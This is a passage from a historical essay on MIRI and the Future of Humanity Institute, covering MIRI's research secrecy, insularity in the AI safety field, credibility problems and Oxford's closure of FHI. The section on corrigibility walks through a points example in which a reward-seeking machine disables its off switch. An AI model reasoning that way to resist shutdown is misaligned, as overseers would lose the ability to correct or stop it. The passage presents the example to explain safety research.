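- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to offset the difficulty with recruiting, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he wrote that the remaining drawbacks would probably be felt in full.

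MIRI deliberately gave up outside correction because it believed that little of what it had been getting was useful. The 2016 reviewers, who found most of its work unimpressive, had given it some reason to think so. But withholding its research also made that belief harder to disprove, because outsiders were unlikely to learn to give better criticism of work they were not allowed to read.

Soares expected the policy to hurt MIRI with donors, but it seems to have done little harm. Open Philanthropy made its largest general grant to MIRI in 2020, the policy's second year. Donors had some warning, because MIRI had said in December 2019 that it was disappointed with its concrete results, but they had very little to read that would explain why.

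### Why did the 2017 programme fail?

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was very hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed.

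Isolation could have made bad execution or a flawed theory harder to notice, but it is almost impossible to establish whether it did. Soares announced the failure without a technical account of it, so outsiders can't tell whether a visitor with different training would have found the problem in 2018. If anything, MIRI's experience in 2020 suggests the opposite. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural areas. They found that research moved faster there, with shorter feedback cycles, and MIRI said the biggest resulting change was its decision to drop the 2017 directions. On this account, the group corrected itself while even more secluded than before, though only after more than three years.

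The choice of agenda is easier to judge, and here MIRI did have a warning. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted that agent foundations would help if deep learning led to transformative AI soon. The new programme was different, but a similar objection applied, since it also set out to avoid the methods that everyone else was using. By 2017 MIRI itself thought this future had become more likely, but it disagreed about what to do. On its view, if only a transparent kind of AI can be made safe, research on opaque systems is wasted however likely they are to arrive first, and an alternative is worth looking for even if the search will probably fail. More contact with machine learning researchers would mostly have repeated an objection that MIRI already knew and had decided not to act on.

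Deep learning also changed what counted as failure. Soares lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. Less than four years is a short time to try to build new foundations for any subject, and without a deadline MIRI might have called the same results a slow start. Some of its staff still hoped to rescue the programme.

The agenda and the deadline therefore probably explain more of the failure than isolation does. Isolation had a clearer effect after the project failed. When a public project fails, other researchers can learn which approaches to avoid and may find a use for parts of the work. MIRI's project had taken up much of its effort for several years, and outsiders learned little except that it had not worked.

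### Was everyone else failing too?

MIRI's leaders did not conclude that researchers closer to machine learning had been right. In 2020 they remained pessimistic about most other proposals and said that whatever they did next would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update said that most work in the alignment field either addressed topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away. It said that MIRI's own research had also made little progress.

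If every approach was failing, MIRI's isolation can't explain why MIRI failed. But whether every approach was failing depends on what counts as progress. MIRI measured progress by how much closer anyone had come to aligning a mind far smarter than people. By that standard, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests achieves almost nothing. A researcher who regards today's systems as practice for later ones would count it as a step forward. It is also awkward that MIRI gave this verdict on the field after spending years avoiding the field's criticism.

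Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, argued the contrary view in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people might get only one chance with a system powerful enough to take over, but he thought they could first learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems, which would fail in less dangerous ways. This is probably the most important disagreement between MIRI and the rest of the field. If Christiano is right, MIRI's distance from machine learning practice cut it off from its best source of evidence, though on MIRI's view that evidence may stop being useful once systems are powerful enough to take over.

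Opinions also varied somewhat within MIRI. Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe, most of them well outside MIRI's own programme. When MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in 2024, a staff member, Lisa Thiergart, added a dissent to the announcement. She thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer term. She wanted MIRI to have more empirical staff and to address technical arguments to government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies.

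A commenter under the same announcement thought MIRI was generalising from too few attempts. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them with nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed that absolute rest existed.

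Research groups that share an assumption can all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If none can succeed unless the same assumption is true, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being true, the probability is at most 10%. Ten failures in the second case would also be much weaker evidence that the problem is hopeless.

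MIRI said it turned to policy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had been more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt to AI development was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week in 2023. That year, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. After years of talking mainly to technical people, MIRI now had a much larger audience. But its research had needed people who could tell whether it was correct, and a general audience's response mostly shows whether an argument is persuasive.

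### A small community

MIRI's secrecy was unusual, but critics have also complained that the wider AI safety community listens mainly to its own members. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities both bring in new members and produce the claims that members believe. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career on the advice of people from the same movement, takes a job at an AI company, and then reads safety research on the same community's forums.

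This mechanism could weaken criticism without anyone suppressing it, since people who find the basic arguments unconvincing rarely stay long enough to comment on the details. However, Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community in depth. Economists and string theorists also train their successors and review each other's papers, and the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than those fields.

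*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes a related complaint about existential risk research as a whole. Both writers knew the institutes from inside, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 2024 reprint describes the field as dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that it says most people do not hold. (Longtermists think that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks.) The paper calls for a wider range of definitions, methods and values. It is based on a critical reading of the field's main texts, so it is better evidence about those texts than about how many researchers agree with them.

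Cremer and Kemp also calculated from Open Philanthropy's database that by December 2021 the foundation had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. The concentration of money caused more controversy than the paper's arguments. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the published text was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Some reviewers tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told her and Kemp in private that criticising effective altruism's central figures could cost them grants.

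Cremer said she did not know whether these fears were justified. Several funders replied under the post that the fears were not justified. One promised the paper would not count against its authors in any grant he decided. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and others offered money for more criticism.

These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but they don't solve the problem Cremer described. A researcher who wrongly believes they will lose a grant for voicing criticism may still keep quiet. This belief is more damaging in a field with one dominant funder, because researchers have few other places to apply.

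One commenter thought the paper was badly argued, and that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. But the commenter also saw that a funder who shares the field's assumptions would have difficulty telling good criticism of them from bad, since both are likely to look mistaken. University departments have this problem too, but a researcher whom one department rejects can usually try another.

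### Counting the insiders

More recently, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used the keywords alone to sort them into safety research, ethics research (on matters such as bias and accountability) and a mixture of the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were within the same group. If two groups of similar size chose their partners at random, about half would be.

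People usually write papers with others in their own specialism, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare this divide with the one between, say, computer vision and robotics, so it is unclear how unusual the divide is. By their own classification, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had touched on both safety and ethics. They left out work that had appeared only as preprints, so the study is a poor guide to MIRI's circle, which often published on forums, and it may miss the most isolated researchers.

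In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for an independent replication, outside audit or external test of the central claim in each of ten alignment papers and found none. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks.

Navaie calculates that, with so few papers, the true share that have such checks could be as high as 28%. He was also the only person who classified them, and a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. He offers the result as a pilot for a larger study. Without a matching sample from the rest of machine learning, it doesn't show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than other machine learning researchers do.

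Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the best description of how the community works day to day. The publication discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the foundation has a stake in the story. The article reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends, partners and donors with the people whose work they assess. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not publish at ordinary machine learning conferences, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

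Academics who study language also complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, kept reinventing existing methods. Isolation led to this duplicated work, which a search of the older literature or a single outside referee could often have prevented.

Working this way is reasonable in some respects. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Academic review in machine learning has also got worse, and some referees have ChatGPT do their reviews. AI companies don't set a good example of openness either. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather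 than whether it was right.

The community also disagrees internally more than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each of them what mistakes the field had made, and their answers included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. The interviewer also met more opposition to standard views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and those who accept such an invitation may be unusually willing to talk, but the interviews show that some insiders make the same criticisms as the field's critics.

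### Did isolation protect good ideas?

Soares defended MIRI's policy by arguing that early scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or lived far from others in their field. A person with a new way of describing something may need time to develop it, and constantly translating it into everyone else's language gets in the way. His main example was Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism that he could not put into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later turned it into a few equations.

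Faraday's work supports the claim that an intuition can be valuable before anyone has formalised it. But he is a poor example of secrecy, because he published his electrical research over many years and Maxwell worked from those publications.

Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown, is a fairer test because MIRI developed the idea early and other researchers later took it up. The idea addresses one of the oldest objections to worrying about AI, that people could just unplug the machine.

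Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone switches it off first, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If it loses 1 point for disabling the switch, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9. A machine that is good at getting points will therefore disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owner.

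An obvious repair is to give the machine 10 points for being switched off as well. It would then get 10 points if it left the switch alone and 9 if it disabled it, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the switch is in the way, and removing it would save effort worth 0.1 points, the machine would get 10.1 points by removing it. Making the machine indifferent to shutdown gives it no reason to keep the switch working, or to put one in any new machine it builds. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong studied repairs of this sort and found none that met all their requirements.

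Outside researchers soon worked on related problems. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley showed in a simple model that a machine that is unsure what its owner wants can have a reason to let the owner switch it off. MIRI's progress was slower. Its research agenda placed corrigibility under error tolerance, the area Soares scored at 1 in both 2015 and 2016.

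Independence helped here because it let MIRI pay people to study the off switch when most AI scientists saw no urgency in it. A grant panel that shared the scepticism of the 2009 AAAI meeting would probably have turned down a proposal to do this work. But the idea did not need protection from criticism. MIRI published it early and unfinished, with a university co-author, at an AAAI workshop. People who said "just unplug it" had arguably helped by raising an objection that needed a proper answer.

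One success is limited evidence, especially when it was picked because it succeeded. The same independence from academic opinion had protected Yudkowsky's early belief, which he held for about six years, that a superintelligence would automatically be good. The research that MIRI protected most carefully, the programme it began in 2017, has not given other researchers any widely used idea comparable to corrigibility.

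## What did standing outside the mainstream cost in credibility?

*Corrigibility*, which MIRI presented at an AAAI workshop in 2015, had a co-author at Oxford. Without checking the mathematics, a busy AI researcher could infer from the venue and the co-author that someone outside MIRI took the work seriously.

Most people judge most research by the standing of the researcher, because they have no time to judge it any other way. A chemist gets standing from a department, a degree and journals whose referees know the subject. AI risk had almost no recognised experts who could vouch for a newcomer, so its researchers had to get their standing from a university, a publisher, a famous ally or a respected conference. *Intellectual Status Isn’t That Different*, a post on Overcoming Bias (a blog that FHI helped to start in 2006), lists connections with high-status people and institutions among the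 markers people use to judge intellectuals.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) proposed that an intellectual movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. Their other three propositions, listed in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), are that a movement does better if it has access to key resources, settings in which it can mobilise people, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to those already in the field. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel about the theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* while running MIRI.

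By 2008 the institutes had some money, as well as blogs and conferences where they could recruit. But few senior AI scientists supported them, and one of the two had "Singularity" in its name.

### The Singularity Summit and the change of name

In 2006 Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute ran until 2012. It attracted some eminent speakers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Other speakers included Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, the magician James Randi and the quiz champion Ken Jennings.

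The Summit was a good way to get attention. When visitors from the institute gave a talk at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, the invitation described the Summit as an event with about 1,000 attendees and coverage in *TIME*, *Forbes* and *The New York Times*. That was impressive for a small charity, but an AI researcher deciding whether to attend the talk would probably have cared more about what the institute had proved or built.

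The word "Singularity" also associated Yudkowsky with Kurzweil, who was far more optimistic about it. A journalist recalls in Scientific American that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. By then Yudkowsky had spent years warning that a superintelligence could kill everyone. The institute kept its name for about ten years after it stopped trying to hasten the Singularity.

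Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation in California, announced in December 2012 that it had bought the Summit. Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had spent 12 years largely on building a movement and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team working on friendly AI.

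The institute also agreed to change its name, so that people would stop confusing it with the buyer, and it gave this agreement as its reason for the change. MIRI (2013) explained that it had done market research to choose the new name, and that researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It therefore picked a name as bland as those of university laboratories. MIRI did not say how many researchers it had asked, or whether "Singularity" was the word that bothered them. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a name could put off the people MIRI wanted to hire.

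### Papers and manners

In 2011, before he became the institute's director, Muehlhauser wrote a guide for it called *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time). He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and thought it still lagged behind Yudkowsky's thinking from about 2001. He suggested that one possible cause was the institute's lack of publications in established peer-reviewed journals, since academics could hardly build on ideas that nobody had presented in their own language. He also thought journal papers would make the institute's views look "less cult-like".

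His main example was Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for giving an AI the aims people would have if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one containing a diamond. You choose box A because you wrongly think the diamond is there. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which you really want box B. Philosophers already had a large literature on this, under names such as "informed desire", and a referee would have expected Yudkowsky to use it.

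Some of this is etiquette, but Muehlhauser also found a problem of substance. Yudkowsky used the word "extrapolated" for two different things. In the case of the boxes, you want the diamond throughout and are only mistaken about how to get it. But he also applied the word to changes in what people want for its own sake, for instance if they had "grown up farther together". It is much less controversial for a machine to correct your mistake about the boxes than to predict how your values would change and act on the prediction. Philosophers distinguish the two, so a reader who knew their work could easily have concluded that Yudkowsky did not know it.

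The institute had reasons not to follow this advice. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* points out that articles on websites had apparently received more attention than journal articles, which took a lot of time and money and had to get past reviewers who disliked novelty. It was easier to work with established academics who had already cleared these hurdles, as Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, was doing. This deliberate policy of borrowing their standing was probably efficient, but the academic tends to get the credit for such work.

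Sympathisers were often harsher than Muehlhauser. In the comments on *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, one reader wrote that the institute "pretends to be even better than science" while failing to publish, and asked what would look like pseudoscience or a cult if this did not. A commenter who had gone to graduate school in physics called a lack of modesty a tell-tale sign of a crank. When a defender of the institute listed Yudkowsky's achievements, including a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction, another reader asked what Harry Potter had to do with saving the world. Someone else replied that the story had been incredibly useful for winning over people their own age. These last two commenters had different audiences in mind. The institute needed young enthusiasts, who could become its staff and donors, but it also needed people who could referee its work.

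One commenter brought up Greg Egan, a science fiction writer who had co-written a paper on quantum gravity. The mathematical physicist John Baez had called him "incredibly smart" and credited him with finding the key approximation. Egan's example suggests that an outsider could earn academics' respect with technical results. The comparison is slightly unfair, because quantum gravity had experts who could recognise a good approximation. But several commenters wanted the institute to try to produce technical results, and one person's top suggestion "by a big margin" was new formal mathematics. MIRI turned to mathematics after 2013, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser's years as director with better relations with AI researchers.

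The damage remained in 2016. In its grant announcement that year, Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". The foundation believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff.

Fear of association is arguably the more serious harm, because it could keep away people who already found the argument convincing. It would also hurt everyone else who worked on the subject, while MIRI had only its own reputation to consider when it chose its words. The foundation named no researcher whom MIRI had put off and gave no example of the behaviour it complained about, so its claim remains an impression. The claim still deserves some weight, because the foundation's staff were in regular contact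 with AI researchers and had little to gain by insulting an organisation they were about to fund.

### What Oxford's name was worth

FHI worked on equally strange subjects but had less trouble being taken seriously. Bostrom explained why in a 2018 poem about the institute, which Sandberg reprints. The poem describes FHI's "unusual proclivities" as "shielded from ridicule" at a university where people still wear mortarboards.

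Being at Oxford did not fully protect FHI from ridicule. Sandberg remembers that many of its topics once met with "sneers of derision". Tabloids made fun of them too, and *The Sun* turned a paper on why advanced aliens might be dormant into a story about lazy robots. Still, newspapers that mocked FHI usually called its researchers Oxford boffins, which gave them some recognition as experts.

In return, FHI had to behave like part of a university. It faced early pressure to write papers that academics would recognise, so job candidates had to look like people who could produce them. By October 2008 FHI had also replaced the grand ambition on its first website with a mission "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions", which Sandberg calls blander.

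MIRI could say what it liked, but it had to persuade readers who had no other reason to trust it. FHI's arrangement was probably better for a body whose members believed that most of its value lay in convincing others to work on the problem, at least until the faculty's restrictions began to hamper FHI.

### Borrowed standing, 2008 to 2016

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gained authority from its publisher, Oxford University Press, and a foreword by Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. The book placed AI beside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, which already had respectable experts, and FHI held a conference on the same range of risks that year. Yudkowsky spoke there and wrote two of the book's chapters, so some of the credibility reached the free-standing institute. When Norvig and Stuart Russell published the third edition of their AI textbook soon afterwards, they discussed friendly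 AI and cited Yudkowsky's chapter. Thousands of students therefore had a textbook that cited a man with no degree in the same way as any other academic source.

FHI's AI conferences, which began in 2011, drew credibility from Oxford and from their speakers. In December 2012 FHI's meeting on the impact of general AI followed a larger conference on how to build it. Shulman gave a talk, and the Singularity Institute awarded a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe AI design to Bill Hibbard, who had been writing about the subject since 2001. A selection of the papers was due to appear in an academic journal. The institute's people gained credibility from the meeting, although researchers who talked openly about human-level AI were also on the margins of their profession. The 2013 conference offered more credibility because its speakers included Russell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

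Work published in a formal venue could still be wrong. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published a study of AI forecasts in a conference's proceedings. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a database compiled by other Singularity Institute researchers. They found that many predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The institute's newsletter now carries a warning that these findings depended on an error in the dataset.

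The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was founded by two eminent academics, Rees and the philosophy professor Huw Price, and by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Price told reporters in 2012 that people tended to regard the danger as flaky, and that he wanted to bring it into the respectable scientific community. Tallinn had become worried about AI through Yudkowsky's writing and had spoken at the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute had therefore helped to persuade one of the founders, but it did not gain credibility from Cambridge's reputation in return. The CNET headline quoted in its newsletter, "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk", mentioned Cambridge but not the institute.

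Oxford University Press was again the publisher of *Superintelligence* (2014), and this time the book also had well-known readers. Russell praised it on the cover. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year. Musk and Gates made the subject famous, but neither was an AI scientist, and some AI scientists disliked the publicity. Andrew Ng, who had taken part in AAAI's 2009 panel, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

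The book also drew serious replies, which earlier warnings had seldom received. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing it in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals, thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable morals. Davis suggested choosing admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He reasoned that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could work out what they would have thought. Bostrom would presumably answer that giving a machine the goal of following the instruction is harder than getting it to understand the instruction.

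In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years and 25% thought it would never happen. None expected it within ten years. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that someone who expects it in 30 years may have good reason to worry now. Their criticism of the survey is convincing, but the results do suggest that the fame of Bostrom's book had not made most senior AI scientists see the risk as urgent. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky often, and MIRI's budget grew over the next two years, but the public mostly associated the argument with Bostrom and Oxford.

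In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico, without journalists. Sandberg counts it among the influential meetings FHI took part in. An open letter followed, with signatures from Stephen Hawking, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 panel. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Almost anyone could sign that, including people who thought worrying about extinction was silly, so the signatures are weak evidence that the signers accepted Bostrom's argument. The letter did make the subject safer to discuss. Russell, Max Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the accompanying list of research priorities and cited several of MIRI's papers. Musk then gave $10 million for research, and MIRI's credibility benefited most directly from winning about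 $250,000 of it in open competition.

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Earlier efforts to gain credibility had relied on people outside AI, or on AI researchers who gave only brief public support. Russell was a leader of the field, and his own research group would now work on the problem. His co-investigators included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel. Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $5.6 million, roughly 11 times its grant to MIRI in the same year.

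MIRI's offices were in the same city, but the centre helped the subject more than it helped MIRI. Russell's students took up the shutdown problem and cited *Corrigibility*. A doctoral student who feared association with MIRI could now work on alignment under a famous professor and earn a Berkeley degree. This largely solved the problem that Open Philanthropy had described, but it also gave good researchers a reason to go elsewhere.

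### The critics' case

Some critics think the subject gained more respect than it deserved. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope that intelligence will spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of utopia, and have together driven the race to build artificial general intelligence.

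Gebru and Torres trace the vision to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist, and they see the same habit of ranking people by intelligence in the later movements. They also argue that an engineer can test a bridge because its purpose and conditions of use are known, whereas a system meant to do everything has no specification to test it against. They conclude that developers should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. They believe talk of utopia and extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

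Parts of this are true of the institutes. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg met through the Extropians list, and human enhancement was FHI's first main topic. Most awkwardly for MIRI, Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at its own conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2010 and got to know Thiel there, who became one of the first investors in DeepMind. MIRI feared a badly designed superintelligence, yet it had helped to launch a company that set out to build general AI. Critics also cited the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, and a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996.

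The most common reply is that an argument's origins do not show whether it is correct. Good described an intelligence explosion in an academic series in 1965, and scientists such as Russell and Hinton came to fear one without belonging to the movements on the list. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a lot. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to the Singularity, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. Transhumanists add that they want individuals to be free to choose, whereas eugenicists used coercion. Gebru and Torres think the problem remains, because free choices can still reflect a belief that some people are worth less than others.

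These replies answer the charge about eugenics better than the charge about the race. Someone can accept that the argument for AI risk stands on its own and still think its proponents should have foreseen that it would also advertise the technology. On the engineering question, Gebru and Torres are closer to MIRI than either side usually admits. MIRI also objects to building systems whose safety nobody can test, and its draft treaty would halt work towards superintelligence while keeping today's safe applications. The two sides disagree about why such systems are dangerous and whether extinction is a realistic outcome.

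On the critics' account, MIRI's poor reputation was useful information to AI scientists who avoided it because they recognised a utopian movement and distrusted its judgement. Those who avoided it because its staff were rude or lacked degrees may have missed something important. Both reasons probably played a part, and Open Philanthropy's remark about fear of association fits either.

### Did low standing slow the field?

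The strongest evidence that standing outside the mainstream reduced credibility comes from 2014 to 2016. Karnofsky thought *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI had made for years. When an Oxford professor made it, AI scientists reviewed it, argued with it and in some cases changed their research. If the case was the same, the different reception plausibly came from who was making it.

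But Bostrom also wrote more clearly, and AI had changed. Selman attributed the shift in opinion mainly to progress in machine perception. Deep learning and Bostrom's book arrived within about two years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

Earlier warnings from people with good credentials are a better comparison. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 about the danger of giving a machine a purpose other than the one we really want. I. J. Good followed five years later. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, published an early form of the instrumental convergence argument. None of them started a research field in AI departments, which shows that high standing was not enough while the machines were weak. Omohundro had spoken at the Singularity Summit, which may have hurt his credibility, but Wiener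 and Good wrote decades before the Singularity Institute existed.

Some scientists also stayed away from the subject for reasons unrelated to status. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson explained why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about it, despite having read Overcoming Bias for two years. His most important reason was that researchers would first have to answer vastly easier questions, and could not. He gave the same reason for not devoting himself to whether P equals NP, which is a respected problem and the most famous open one in his own field.

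FHI's surveys of AI researchers, a practice that Sandberg says it pioneered, suggest something similar. In the survey that Katja Grace led with help from FHI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. Very few of the respondents worked on preventing it. So by 2016 many AI researchers would admit to some risk, at least anonymously, and something other than disbelief was keeping them from the work. It could have been embarrassment, but it could as easily have been a lack of funding or of any obvious way to start.

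Better evidence could come from sending AI researchers the same unfamiliar alignment paper, with MIRI's name on half the copies and Berkeley's on the rest, and comparing their ratings. This would measure the credibility penalty today but give only a rough idea of its size in 2010. Interviews with people who considered working on alignment and decided against it would be the best source for the earlier period. Open Philanthropy's staff must have heard some of their reasons, but the foundation published only its conclusion.

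Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and Russell founded his centre at a leading university in 2016, so low standing cannot have delayed that kind of academic work by more than about 15 years. For most of that time, few learning systems were capable enough to make good test subjects. Deep learning began to win over AI researchers in about 2012, so the tools existed for around four years before Russell founded his centre. Low standing may well explain part of that delay. Before 2012, it more likely kept theorists out of the field, since they needed no learning systems to study the problem and might have joined MIRI if its name had looked better on a CV.

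## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

In 2020 FHI became unable to hire anyone, and on 16 April 2024 Oxford closed it. The university has never publicly given a reason. Most of the evidence about why comes from FHI's side, although several former staff put much of the blame on FHI's own management.

### Too big for its faculty

Sandberg reports that the donation behind FHI's 2018 grant was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy at the time. He believes the reinsurance project, which came through FHI, was also the faculty's first collaboration with industry. According to Ough, FHI had about 40 staff by the end of the decade and was larger than the faculty that housed it. He gives no figure for the faculty, and the comparison may depend on how he counts philosophers who also hold college posts. Most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers by then, so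 the faculty was managing many people whose work it had no special ability to judge.

All this made work for the faculty's administrators, and FHI added to it by hiring on short contracts. If nearly all of its 40 staff had contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts would have ended each year, each requiring an extension or a new search. A department whose lecturers stay for decades has far fewer contracts to extend and posts to fill. FHI also had interns, summer fellows and visitors who came and went.

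FHI's relations with the faculty had been poor long before the institute reached this size. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became the first executive director of the Cambridge centre, dealt with the faculty as an FHI administrator for four years in the first half of the 2010s. He later wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thinks he partly repaired its relations with the philosophers and the Oxford Martin School, at least temporarily.

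Several former staff told Ough that things got worse in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty. Timpson declined to comment. The timing is weak evidence against him. FHI received its biggest grant that year and launched its Research Scholars Programme and doctoral scholarships, so any new chair would have taken on a more demanding institute than the previous chair had.

### What the friction was like

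Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who first came to FHI as a volunteer to help with basic office tasks, wrote the 308 emails behind one approved grant. He confirmed this in a comment under a forum post of Sandberg's report. FHI's staff jokingly made the number a unit of work called "the Oxford". At five minutes an email, one Oxford is about 26 hours, or more than three working days.

FHI broke rules too, mostly small ones. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI also once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. A university is responsible for its employees' data and safety, so it had reason to take even small breaches seriously. Repeated breaches also give administrators a reason to check a group's next request more carefully, which would have slowed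 FHI's requests further.

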